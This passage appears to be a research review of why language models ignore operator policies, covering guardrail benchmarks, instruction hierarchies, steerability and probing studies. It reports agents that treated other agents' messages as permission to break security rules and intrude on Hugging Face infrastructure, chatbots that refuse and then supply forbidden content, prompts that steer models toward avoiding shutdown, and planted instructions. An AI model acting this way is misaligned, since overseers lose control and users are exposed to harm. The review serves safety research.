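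GPT-3 had no remembered meaning of "parkinse" that could have caused these errors, although a general tendency to answer yes might have contributed. It may also have misunderstood the question. Two worked examples raised its score on the smallest statutes to 100%, and some other phrasings of the question lowered it almost to chance. But on statutes with three alternatives per term and three levels of definition, it reached only 81% even with examples. In one error, it looked at subsection (b)(2) when the question was about (c)(2).

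Real statutes are a poor way to repeat this test on newer models, because those models can apply the law accurately without being given its text. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compared programs that a model wrote to calculate US tax. Programs written without any legal text gave the right amount, to within a dollar, 97.0% of the time, and those written from the current law did so 96.3% of the time.

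Current models handle small invented vocabularies well. Wu and Xiao made up terms for a trading desk and a restaurant group, using both new words and common words with new meanings. Given a short definition, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 97% of 456 questions correctly and GPT-6-astra 98%. Each question needed only one definition, so in that respect these questions were easier than ones that require a chain of definitions.

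Models still perform worse on longer tasks. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on US bankruptcy law, which lets people keep certain property from their creditors, such as up to $4,450 of a car's value. The prompt supplies the statutes and tells the model to use nothing else. Each extra possession makes the task harder, because it may have to share an allowance with the others. Performance dropped sharply only when the task required a long chain of reasoning or included statements that obscured the facts.

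### Rules that change other rules

SafePyramid, a guardrail benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, tests the same difficulty in safety policies. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots with three policies. The model has to list every rule the chatbot broke, which is about six per case on average.

At the lowest level, L0, the model can check each rule separately. L1 adds exceptions and conditions. In one example, a user on deadline and under pressure from an editor asks about using a named person's social media posts. A basic rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance isn't legal advice. The deadline triggers an exception that waives this rule but requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves. L2 keeps this structure but rewrites the policy with entirely fictional concepts and terms, which makes it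 the closest current equivalent of the nonsense statutes.

| Level | Average rules per policy | GPT-5.5: exact list | Claude Opus 4.7: exact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: independent rules | 16.1 | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| L1: exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 35.3% | 30.4% |
| L2: fictional framework | 33.0 | 12.9% | 13.7% |

An exact list is a demanding standard, since one mistake spoils the whole answer. The rates of disagreement over individual rules imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged roughly 4% of the rules at L0 and L1, and perhaps 7% at L2. If a model is right about each rule 96% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 16 rules right in about half of cases and all 29 in about a third:

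$$0.96^{16} \approx 0.52 \qquad 0.96^{29} \approx 0.31$$

Most of the drop from L0 to L1 could therefore come from the larger number of rules rather than from exceptions being especially hard. The fictional framework seems to make each rule harder.

Errors in the answer key would also lower the scores. Three language models decided by majority vote which rules each chatbot had broken. Human experts reviewed a sample of these labels and agreed with more than 90% of them. If 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match the answer key only 72% of the time at L0 and 51% at L2. GPT-5.4 was one of the models that voted on the L2 labels, but it produced the exact list of violations in only 16% of the L2 cases it was tested on. Voting is easier than the test, though, because it involves answering one checklist question at a time rather than finding every violation.

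The strongest evidence that models have trouble carrying out the rules comes from changing how much of the policy they must handle at once. Zhang and colleagues also asked about one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy already organised. At L1, the share of exact lists rose from 2.0% to 42.3% for OpenAI's guardrail model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, and from 35.3% to 51.5% for GPT-5.5. The conversations and models were the same, so any prior about the content should have been too. At L2, however, GPT-5.5 did not improve with this help. More reasoning raised its score considerably at L2, somewhat at L1 and hardly at all at L0.

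Many individual errors also look like misreading. At L0, models reacted to a phrase that resembled a rule without checking who had said it, so GPT-5.5 could treat the chatbot as endorsing a view it had only quoted or had denied. At L1, a single phrase often led models to apply an exception that the rest of the conversation ruled out.

SafePyramid doesn't show how much priors matter, because it doesn't compare rules that reverse a model's default with rules that agree with it. The fictional terms at L2 didn't help, even though replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers sometimes helped Alloula and colleagues' judges. This could mean that familiar words aren't the main obstacle, but L2 also makes it harder for a model to use its ordinary sense of what is harmful, which may help it apply an ordinary policy.

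### Company policies, alone and combined

In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots follow company rules about what they may discuss. They invented eight organisations, including a carmaker whose chatbot must not mention other manufacturers and a healthcare provider whose chatbot must not diagnose patients. Some of the 5,920 test requests were plainly allowed or forbidden. Others were allowed but looked forbidden, or were forbidden but hidden in a hypothetical story or an indirect question.

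The table shows how often the chatbots responded correctly. In the last column, a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, first read the same rules and blocked any request it judged to be forbidden.

| Request | Seven models, policy in the prompt | Five of them, with a filter in front |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 98–100% | 93–95% |
| Allowed but looks forbidden | 80–97% | 35–38% |
| Plainly forbidden | 13–40% | 97% |
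| Forbidden but disguised | 3–20% | 54–61% |

The chatbots' failures on plainly forbidden requests don't seem to come from misreading the rules. A much weaker model recognised nearly all of these requests from the same rules when it only had to allow or block them. That model relied on shallow cues, since it also blocked almost two-thirds of the harmless requests that looked forbidden, but it passed most of the plainly allowed ones. The chatbots may therefore have understood the prohibition and answered anyway because developers train them to help. In more than 60% of their failures on disguised requests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 began with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content, so they had evidently noticed some problem with the request.

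When the models were told to refuse immediately, their scores on forbidden requests changed by about two percentage points at most, which also suggests that they didn't simply miss the rule. But a chatbot got credit on a forbidden request only if it explicitly refused, so one that discussed the company's own cars and politely left out the competitors would have failed.

In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a very different problem when they combined rules. In 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots, 47.6% of requests involved more than one policy, and chatbots made errors on these about three times as often as on other requests. For example, a customer with diabetes who asks about lunch might be entitled to a description of the products but not to personal medical advice, so the chatbot should answer only part of the request.

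The researchers generated 30 companies with 882 rules and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. Every request came with a short list of what a good response must include and avoid. Across nine models, the failure rate was 33.1%, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. For five of the models, the researchers also split each request into simpler ones that tested a single rule, and the error rate on those was only 2.4% to 4.2%. In 14% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the model handled every rule correctly on its own but failed when the rules were combined.

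Length doesn't seem to explain the difference. The shortest quarter of the combined requests had an error rate of 29% and the longest quarter 31%, and requests involving three rules were no harder than those involving two. The overall rate is not typical of ordinary use, though, because the requests targeted likely weak points. Two models had error rates of 4% to 11% on requests written for the same companies with less targeted methods.

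The low error rates on single rules aren't directly comparable with the results from Choi and colleagues, which they seem to contradict. The later study used mostly newer models, and its scoring didn't always require a refusal. Still, it shows that a model can follow each rule separately but fail to satisfy all of them in one response.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in the model they used for grading, Gemini 3 Flash. When it received the short list of requirements, it agreed with human graders on 80.5% of 200 responses and caught 70% of the errors. With the company's full set of rules, it agreed on 56.5% and caught 26%. The responses and the standard were the same, but with the full set the model had to work out which rules applied.

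### Removing a rule and reordering the rest

Two changes to a policy can help distinguish a strong prior from poor execution. One is to delete the rule that a text has broken. When Li and colleagues did this in the removal test from *LPG*, DynaGuard-8B usually still judged the text "unsafe". The rule wasn't necessary for those verdicts, and a prior against the content could be responsible.

They also kept every rule but reversed or shuffled the list. The order has no meaning in these policies, so the verdict should stay the same whether a model applies the rules correctly or ignores them and judges the text from a firm prior. A verdict that changes with the order therefore suggests that the model uses the rules but applies them badly, perhaps by giving too much weight to those in certain positions.

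Average consistency across the orderings ranged from 66% for GuardReasoner-3B, a small reasoning guardrail, to 89% for Qwen3-4B with reasoning (80% without). DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the order changed, so it did badly on both tests. Some of the changed verdicts could be due to chance variation, which Weng and colleagues measured by rerunning identical prompts.

Another result makes the removal test harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues deleted the whole policy, all three models in that comparison mostly answered "safe", and their F1 scores fell below 6%. A strong prior that these texts were unsafe should have survived the deletion. So when DynaGuard still labels a text "unsafe" after losing only one rule, the remaining rules are probably contributing. It may be applying a neighbouring rule too broadly, much as GPT-3 applied the wrong subsection, or it may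 have learned that the presence of a policy often signals a violation.

Removing the relevant rule is most informative when the model is also tested with the whole policy removed. If the verdict stays the same in both tests, it probably comes from a prior. This seems to be true of Alloula and colleagues' judges, whose accuracy hardly changed without their ordinary policy. If the verdict changes only when the whole policy is removed, the model is probably misapplying another rule.

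### Reclaimed slurs and incomplete rubrics

Some failures fit both explanations. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation systems and general models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that members of the targeted groups sometimes use with pride or affection. Annotators from those groups had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with the annotators was low, between −0.10 and 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

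Adding definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. The prompt described reclaimed use in terms of pride, camaraderie and group identity, and those words then often appeared in the explanations. "Reclamatory", also from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. Most of Gemma 2's label changes brought it closer to the annotators, while Llama 3 and WildChat changed correct labels to incorrect ones more often than the reverse.

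A strong association between slurs and hate could produce this result, with the model choosing a label first and then explaining it in the definition's words. But the definition is also hard to apply, because it depends on whether the writer belongs to the group. A short post may not reveal this, and the annotators had assumed that the writer did belong. A useful test would be to state the writer's identity in the prompt. If a model still called a clearly affectionate post derogatory, the association would be the more likely cause. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o, are also fairly old.

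A similar ambiguity arises when an LLM judge compares two answers under a rubric (a list of grading criteria). *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a question about getting to campus. One names two travel options and their cost, and the other recommends one option in a few words. If the rubric values all these qualities but doesn't say how much each one counts, it doesn't determine which reply is better.

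They gave judges an explicit rule for such cases. An answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none; otherwise, the judge must say the result is undetermined. The rule specifically forbids choosing whichever answer wins on more criteria. When told how the answers compared on each criterion, six open models running without reasoning got every clear win and tie right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the cases that should have been undetermined. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the two had swapped places, it had chosen the one that won on more criteria.

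That looks like a default overriding an instruction, since the rule was explicit and the models didn't have to interpret any text. But with reasoning turned on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. The reasoning either helped them carry out the rule or gave them a chance to set aside a habit, and these results don't show which.

When the judges read the answers themselves, errors also came from how they assessed the content. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol never named an unsupported winner in 400 presentations of artificial examples. On pairs of real responses where four human raters agreed that the criteria pointed in different directions, it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In all 16, it assessed the criteria differently from the raters but applied the rule correctly to its own assessment. In Alloula and colleagues' terms, the errors were in $h$,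 which describes the content, and $g$ made none.

When the rubric left the trade-offs unspecified, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of the 400 artificial conflicts, and in 119 of those it didn't state its assumption. The model had no rule to follow in these cases, so it didn't fail to follow one, but an operator could easily think it had if the model's assumption differed from what the operator had in mind.

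Written policies often have gaps of this kind. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) left the model and the official policy unchanged but added a list of rules learned from a few hundred labelled examples. The model had to check the exceptions in each section before the violations. This raised macro-F1, which averages F1 across the possible labels, by 4.2 to 11.1 points on two collections of offensive posts and one of unfair contract terms. Because the list both added guidance and improved the order of the checks, the result doesn't separate their effects. But it does show that clearer rules can correct many decisions without changing what the model learned in training.

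### One definition at a time

Poor reading can't easily explain a failure to follow a single, clear definition, at least in the strongest models. Wu and Xiao removed the redefinition from items where GPT-6-astra and GPT-5.6-terra had nearly always followed it, and both models then gave the usual meaning about 98% of the time. The models therefore had a strong default, and one sentence was enough to override it. This result also counts against the view that priors generally defeat rules.

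Commercial contracts are harder, and supplying the definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy on questions about them only from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of 320 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones. Some definitions refer to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Some questions were also faulty. When two models checked 20 of them, both supported the stored answer for only 13.

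In practice, the definition may never reach the model. When Wu and Xiao used a search system to select passages from the contracts, those passages included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The resulting errors can look as if the model had read the definition and ignored it. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. Across all the synthetic questions, 41% of its errors recurred in all ten repeated answers. For redefined common words, its stated confidence identified the errors no better than chance. An operator who sees a model repeat the same confident mistake should therefore first check that the rule was in the context.

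### Error patterns that separate the explanations

The comparison requires a policy that is complete, unambiguous and present in the prompt. Researchers can then vary one thing at a time and see how the errors change.

| Change | If a prior overrides the rule | If the model carries out the rules poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole policy | The wrong verdict usually stays the same | The wrong verdict often changes |
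| Reorder the rules | Little effect | Some verdicts change |
| Show only the relevant rule | The error remains | The error often disappears |
| Keep the structure but use a neutral subject | The error disappears | The error remains |
| Reverse what the rule requires | Errors favour the model's default | Errors occur in both directions |

The last two changes are the most useful, because reordering and isolating rules can also affect a model with a strong prior. A long policy might weaken the influence of each rule until the model falls back on its default. Errors would then increase with the number of rules, as they would under poor execution, but most would resemble what the model does without a policy.

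The combined company policies may be an example. Chatbots had their highest error rate, 55%, on requests designed to get them to give restricted information before checking a required condition. A helpful chatbot would answer too soon by default. But some chatbots also withheld information they should have given, which a prior toward helping doesn't explain.

A study would need short and long policies to measure the two effects separately, each in one version that agrees with the model's default and another that reverses it. If only length matters, compliance with both versions should fall at the same rate as rules are added. If only the prior matters, the model should fail to follow the reversed version even when it contains a single rule. If the gap in compliance between the versions grows with length, the difficulty of the policy is making the prior harder to override.

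## The view that rules differ because they carry authority

If a model's developer never gave operators the power to change a behaviour, a model that declines an operator's rule about it is working as intended. Both explanations so far leave out this case and treat an ignored rule as a mistake. A rule is judged by who issued it and whether that party may decide the matter, rather than by whether it is true, as a document's claims are.

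A rule against mentioning alcohol takes effect because the operator issued it. The same sentence has no force in a web page that the judge is grading, so the model has to keep track of where the sentence came from. The source of a claim also matters, but only as evidence of whether the claim is true.

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, makes a similar distinction for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Factual conflicts concern what is true, while conflicts over formats, procedures and permissions concern what ought to be done. In one of Pandey's examples, an agent's stored notes contain a user's instruction never to migrate a database without approval, but a company procedure requires an immediate migration when the database's structure doesn't match. More evidence about the database wouldn't settle this conflict, because somebody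 has to have the final say.

### What operators may change

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe who has the final say over what. OpenAI introduced the current version of its document, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, operators (whom OpenAI calls developers) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits that remain.

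OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority. Neither operators nor users can override a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, so a model should refuse to help make a bomb no matter who asks. Instructions can override a larger set of defaults. For example, models should not normally be abusive, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. This explanation predates the October update, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

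Anthropic's constitution contains defaults that operators can change, such as the one on violence in fiction, and "hard constraints" that nobody can lift. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) gives a ban on helping with bioweapons as an example of a hard constraint. Anthropic limits these constraints to a few high-stakes behaviours because rigid rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. For other behaviours, it explains its reasons and relies on Claude's judgement, so an operator can't always know in advance whether Claude will accept an unusual rule.

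These limits affect how to read the experiments on judges. One of the policies that Alloula and colleagues tested counted any mention of self-harm as safe. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted models to obey operators and users except in certain categories, and listed instructions for self-harm as an example of a harmful response. A judge that labels a text "safe" doesn't give anyone such instructions, but in a live product its label may determine whether a user sees them. A model could therefore have learned to resist that kind of policy for good reason.

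A flip rate counts this resistance as failure. Suppose 20 of 100 conflicting cases would require a model to cross a limit its developer had set. A model that did exactly what its developer wanted would have an override success rate of 80%. To interpret a lower score, researchers would need to know which of the required changes the operator had the right to make.

### How models rank instructions

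An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, define it by the condition that a model should follow a lower-priority instruction, such as a user's request, only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one, such as a policy in the system prompt. Text from web pages and software tools ranks below both.

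In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models from 2024 followed this order when only formatting was at stake. They combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints. In one case, the system prompt required at least ten sentences, while the user asked for a blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than five. They tested each pair both ways, swapping which constraint was in the system prompt, for a total of 1,200 cases. A program checked which constraint each response satisfied.

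The table gives results for the simply worded prompts. In the last two columns, the prompt labelled the constraints and stated which one took priority. The researchers put that statement in the system prompt in one version and in the user's message in the other.

| Model | One constraint, no conflict | Obeys the system prompt over the user | Priority stated in the system prompt | Priority stated in the user's message |
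|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 38.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 37.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 75.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 71.4% | 75.1% |

A model that ignored rank and always followed one of the two constraints would score about half its figure in the first column. The two OpenAI models scored close to that, and the others scored far below it. The OpenAI models showed some sign of their training in instruction hierarchies, because when they mentioned the conflict, they almost never obeyed the user's constraint. But they rarely mentioned it, and when they did, about half of their responses satisfied neither constraint.

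The last two columns suggest that the larger models could follow an explicit ranking of instructions but had trouble inferring one from the fact that one instruction was in the system prompt. Stating the priority in the user's message worked at least as well as stating it in the system prompt, so the source of an instruction seems to have had little effect on these models.

Geng and colleagues also put both constraints in the user's message without ranking them, to see which one each model preferred. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, ten or more sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out specified keywords to including them. Other preferences varied between models. For instance, Qwen favoured responses under 50 words, and the smaller Llama favoured responses over 300. The models often kept to these preferences whichever constraint had priority. These preferences are clear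 examples of trained defaults, since no developer forbids operators from asking for capital letters.

### Longer rankings and missing ones

Newer models mostly handle two levels of priority well. Pandey reports that GPT-5.4 scores above 99% on conventional tests of this kind. But agents may receive instructions from many more sources, including other agents and company databases, so a benchmark called ManyIH-Bench uses up to 12 levels across 853 tasks. GPT-5.4 got only 39.5% of these right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten models tested, got 42.7%. Accuracy fell as the number of levels increased. It also fell by about eight points when the benchmark expressed the same order of priority with a different kind of number.

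That last result looks more like poor execution than a problem with authority. The instructions' order of priority hadn't changed, so a model that understood that order had no new reason to disobey. Pandey also describes diagnostic work that divides failures of hierarchy into three stages. A model may fail to find the relevant instructions, fail to work out which of them apply, or fail to carry out a correct decision in its response. Only the second failure is specific to authority, since the others could happen with any long policy.

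Pandey wrote 52 scenarios in which a user's stored preference contradicted a company procedure and nothing in the prompt showed which ranked higher. In one, the stored note gave an old server address for deploying software, while the procedure required a new one. Across 1,383 runs, the three open models tested did not consistently follow either source. When the procedure appeared closer to the task, the models followed it more often in factual and procedural conflicts, but less often in conflicts over format.

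If models judged facts by their truth and rules by their authority, factual conflicts should produce different results from conflicts over rules. Here the results for factual and procedural conflicts were similar, though the comparison isn't clean because the "factual" scenarios included mandates, such as the requirement to use the new server. Stating that the procedure took absolute precedence made the two stronger models follow it more often, but they still failed to do so in 3% to 10% of cases. The smallest model followed it less often on factual and procedural conflicts. In 89% of all runs, the agent didn't tell the user about the contradiction, so an operator who hadn't planned for it would probably never find out.

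### A proposal to leave ethics to the prompt

Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by training fewer defaults into models in the first place. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, propose that a model should learn to reason about ethics in general and take its particular values from a policy in the prompt. They give three reasons:

- People in different cultures and applications rank values differently, and no single ranking suits them all.
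- The data used to train values into models over-represents some societies, particularly Western ones.
- Some applications need behaviour that would be wrong elsewhere. A model trained to end any rude conversation would be useless in customer service, where many callers are angry.

They define an ethical policy as an order of priority among moral principles. If $x$ is a dilemma, $\pi$ a policy and $y$ an answer, they write

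$$x \wedge \pi \vdash_e y$$

when $y$ is a valid way to resolve $x$ under $\pi$. In one dilemma, Monica did most of the work on a research paper, but her friend Aisha, who fell ill, needs to be first author to get into a PhD programme. Under a policy that puts the well-being of others above professional duty, Monica should offer Aisha first authorship. Under the reverse policy she shouldn't. If the policy doesn't settle the question, the model should answer that it can't decide.

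Rao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on four dilemmas with 18 policies each. GPT-4 gave the expected answer 93% of the time. GPT-3 scored 53%, about what guessing would give, because it seldom changed the answer it gave without a policy. ChatGPT scored 68%, while the older model it was based on scored 83%. The researchers suspect that the extra training on human preferences made ChatGPT more rigid. This supports the first explanation, that strong priors override policies. However, the expected answers are open to dispute. Five human volunteers each agreed with only 45 to 51 of the 72, and their majority view agreed with 58.

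All the models had trouble with the dilemma of Rajesh, who can get a home near his work in an Indian village only by deceiving his neighbours about eating meat. GPT-4 told him to take the home even under a policy that put compassion for the neighbours' beliefs first. Its stated reason was that he could keep eating meat while respecting those beliefs. Rao and colleagues attribute such answers to a bias toward individualism. GPT-4's answer could also be a misreading, since it presents the deception as a form of respect.

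The proposal is closer to current practice than it first appears. Rao and colleagues accept that models might need a small set of broad values that the community agrees on, which resembles the developers' hard rules. The remaining disagreement is about how much else to train in. OpenAI and Anthropic give their models extensive defaults and let operators change many of them, whereas Rao and colleagues would have the operator supply most of those values from the start.

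Two arguments in Millière's (2025) *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* bear on this proposal, though he isn't replying to it. He thinks that a fairly simple set of norms could win broad agreement and still rule out clearly unsafe behaviour in chatbots, which weakens the objection that no common values exist. He also argues that models, including recent reasoning models, can't reliably recognise and resolve conflicts between norms, because training gives them only shallow habits, and that people with bad intentions can exploit these conflicts. If he is right, a model with few fixed values would depend on an ability it doesn't have. GPT-4's high score does little to answer this, because the policies stated which principle should take priority. The most specific ones named the people and duties involved and left little ethical reasoning to do.

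The proposal also has a gap concerning authority. Rao and colleagues treat a prompt as a task, a policy and a user's input joined into one text. They note that people might subvert a policy placed in a prompt, but they don't explain how a model should tell which sentences belong to the policy and which to the input. A model with few values of its own would depend heavily on making that distinction correctly.

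### Authorised and unauthorised steerability

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorised from unauthorised steerability. Authorised steerability is the ability of a system's builders and users to get the behaviour they intend. Unauthorised steerability is the ability of attackers to get behaviour the system should not allow. A system needs a lot of authorised steerability to be safe and little unauthorised steerability to be secure.

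Operators complicate the definition because they are authorised to make some changes and not others. An operator may forbid a model from mentioning alcohol but may not lift the ban on helping with bioweapons. Authorisation therefore depends on both who gives the instruction and which behaviour it changes, so a model can't establish it just by checking that the instruction is in the system prompt.

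Hoscilowicz measured how much a short addition to the prompt could change Qwen3 models' responses to 76 scenarios about behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. One addition encouraged the model to prioritise finishing its objective, and the other required it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The instruction-trained 30-billion-parameter model proposed or endorsed the unwanted behaviour in 82% of scenarios with the first addition and 3% with the second. For the base version, which had no post-training, the figures were 60% and 25%. Instruction training had made the model easier to steer in both directions.

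This has an important consequence for attempts to fix ignored policies. A method that makes a model give more weight to everything in its context will also give more weight to misleading documents and planted instructions. Suppose a method multiplies the odds that the model follows any piece of text by a factor $k$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = k \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of following the text before the change and $p'$ is the chance afterwards. As an invented example, suppose a model follows 80% of an operator's unusual rules and 5% of planted instructions. With $k = 4$, it will follow 94% of the rules and 17% of the planted instructions. A modest gain in obedience to the operator can therefore come with a threefold rise in obedience to whoever planted the instructions.

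Most current models already accept a single false sentence in a document, so the method would have little resistance to remove. It would mainly affect well-learned facts, where models still sometimes give the answer they learned in training instead of the document's. Those learned answers are the ones most worth keeping when the document is wrong.

The danger exists even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents, during an evaluation, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system prompts. They followed their context too readily and misjudged who had authority in it.

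A safer method would raise obedience only to sources entitled to it. Chen and colleagues trained two small models on 9,544 pairs of instructions that each ask the model to process the other. The system prompt might require the model to put tags around the user's message, while the user asks it to swap capitals and lowercase in the system prompt. The correct response puts tags around the user's words without obeying them. On four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, they measured

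$$\text{conflict resistance} = \frac{\text{performance with a conflicting instruction}}{\text{performance without one}}$$

The training raised this by 34.3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 in Gemma4-12B. In one test, the models had to translate a French text that contained a question. Qwen answered the question before training and translated it afterwards. When this training was combined with older examples, some scores rose above 100%, meaning that a model did better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues regard this as over-defence. They didn't test attackers who adapt to the training.

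Training a model in this kind of selective obedience may not help with the alcohol rule, because it teaches the model to put the system prompt above other messages in its context. A judge that passes the wine question has received no conflicting message, only a rule that contradicts its trained default. A model could learn to rank every source correctly and still give too much weight to that default.

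### Harmless rules that models ignore

The authority view explains why a capable model might understand a rule and still be right not to follow it. It also explains why the same sentence should change a model's behaviour when an operator writes it but not when it appears in a retrieved page, which neither a strong prior nor poor reading accounts for.

This view explains the failures that researchers have measured less well. Two Claude models had trouble calling harmful requests safe under the ball-sports rule. That could reflect a limit on what operators may redefine, but a strong prior would predict the same trouble. Most of the other judges that Alloula and colleagues tested applied the ball-sports rule but resisted the altered safety policies. If a fixed limit were the cause, they should have resisted both.

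Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with numbers also led the judges to change more verdicts, although the operator's authority was the same. The neutral labels may have hidden that the judge was approving harmful material, but then a change of wording could defeat the safeguard.

Company rules are harder for the authority view to explain. A carmaker is clearly entitled to stop its chatbot from mentioning other manufacturers, yet the chatbots that Choi and colleagues tested usually failed to refuse requests that such rules prohibited. The 2024 models' persistent use of lowercase is an even simpler example. No developer has reserved these decisions for itself, and ignoring such a rule protects nobody.

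A defender of the view could reply that the chatbots misjudged rank and put the user's request above the operator's rule. Some probably did. But that makes the failure a mistake about authority rather than a justified refusal, and the mistake should disappear when no user is asking for anything, as when a judge grades stored texts under a harmless rule. Researchers could give the judge the alcohol rule, state that the operator has the right to set it, and remove every competing instruction. If the judge still passes the wine question, authority can't be the reason.

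## Whether facts and rules compete in the same parts of the network

Suppose a judge model treats the operator's ban on alcohol as legitimate and interprets it correctly, but still passes the wine question because training favours "safe". This resembles answering "Warsaw" in that training overrides the context, but the two failures may arise in different parts of the network.

The weakest claim is that the two failures behave alike. For example, repeating the text might make both rarer, and both might be more common when the model learned its original answer well. Researchers can test this by counting answers under matched conditions, but similar error rates wouldn't show that both failures arise in the same parts of the network, because unrelated faults can occur equally often. Even the claim that they behave alike is uncertain, since Alloula and colleagues found that how readily judges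 used new information didn't predict how readily they adopted new policies.

A stronger claim is that the network does the same kind of computation for facts and policies. A stored answer and an answer based on the text would both reach the end of the prompt, and the model would output the one with more support. To show this for policies, researchers would need to find both verdicts inside the network, then show that the default verdict returns when they block the policy and that the policy's verdict replaces it when they strengthen the policy. Facts and policies could still use entirely different attention heads.

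The strongest claim is that the same attention heads or directions determine the outcome of conflicts over both facts and rules. To support this claim, researchers would have to find these components using only conflicts over facts, then show that changing them while the model applies a policy changes its verdict. Changing random components should have little effect.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, used this kind of evidence to answer a different question: whether instruction tuning replaces the heads that settle factual conflicts. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. By their main measure, at least eight of the ten most influential heads were the same in both versions. When they replaced the outputs of five context heads with those heads' average outputs, the base models followed a false sentence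 31 to 83 percentage points less often. Doing the same to five random heads from the later layers changed the rate by an average of at most 3 points. A comparison of facts with policies would need similar controls.

### Conflicts between instructions

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) tested whether different conflicts between instructions share a representation. It extended the formatting conflicts of Geng and colleagues to 120,000 prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. In some prompts, the system prompt and the user made incompatible demands. In the others, the user's message contained both demands and attributed them to people or sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of professionals.

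Zeng trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the final token's vector which demand the response would obey. The probes worked well for every kind of conflict, with AUCs above 0.89, and most of the improvement came by about layer 10 of 32. The directions that predicted the outcome of the three social conflicts resembled one another, but the direction that predicted obedience to the system prompt was almost completely dissimilar to them. All the conflicts used the same types of formatting demands, so the difference must come from how the prompt presented the two sides.

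This is evidence, but not proof, that no single signal settles every conflict. The network may not use the information a probe finds, and two probes could pick up different traces of the same process, especially when only one set of prompts has a system message.

Zeng next measured how far the model's attention to each demand raised or lowered the score of the response's first token. One demand raised the score while the other lowered it in 25.6% of the system–user prompts and 16.4% of the majority–minority prompts. In those cases, the most plausible reading of the figures is that the system prompt won 11% of the time and the majority won 72%. The model seems to detect a clash with the system prompt fairly often but rarely resolves it in the system prompt's favour. The measure is crude because it divides each contribution by the sum of both. If that sum is negative, the "winner" is the demand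 that lowered the chosen token's score more.

Finally, Zeng tried to make the model obey the system prompt as readily as it obeyed a majority by adding the difference between the average vectors for the two kinds of conflict. When the system prompt required at least ten uses of "like" and the user wanted fewer than two, strong steering produced 20 uses. With the demands swapped, it produced 339, nearly all in a repeated, ungrammatical phrase. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following regardless of who gives the instruction. But some of the effect may come from damage to the text. Random vectors also changed some responses, and on a question about China's capital, steering shortened the answers whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity.

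*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered the same model more successfully. It fitted a separate direction to each of four formatting conflicts and steered with their average, which raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Directions chosen for separating the pooled examples well gave much less control. Zeng's vector may therefore have failed because of how it was built, not because the model lacks a usable signal. Neither study tested safety rules.

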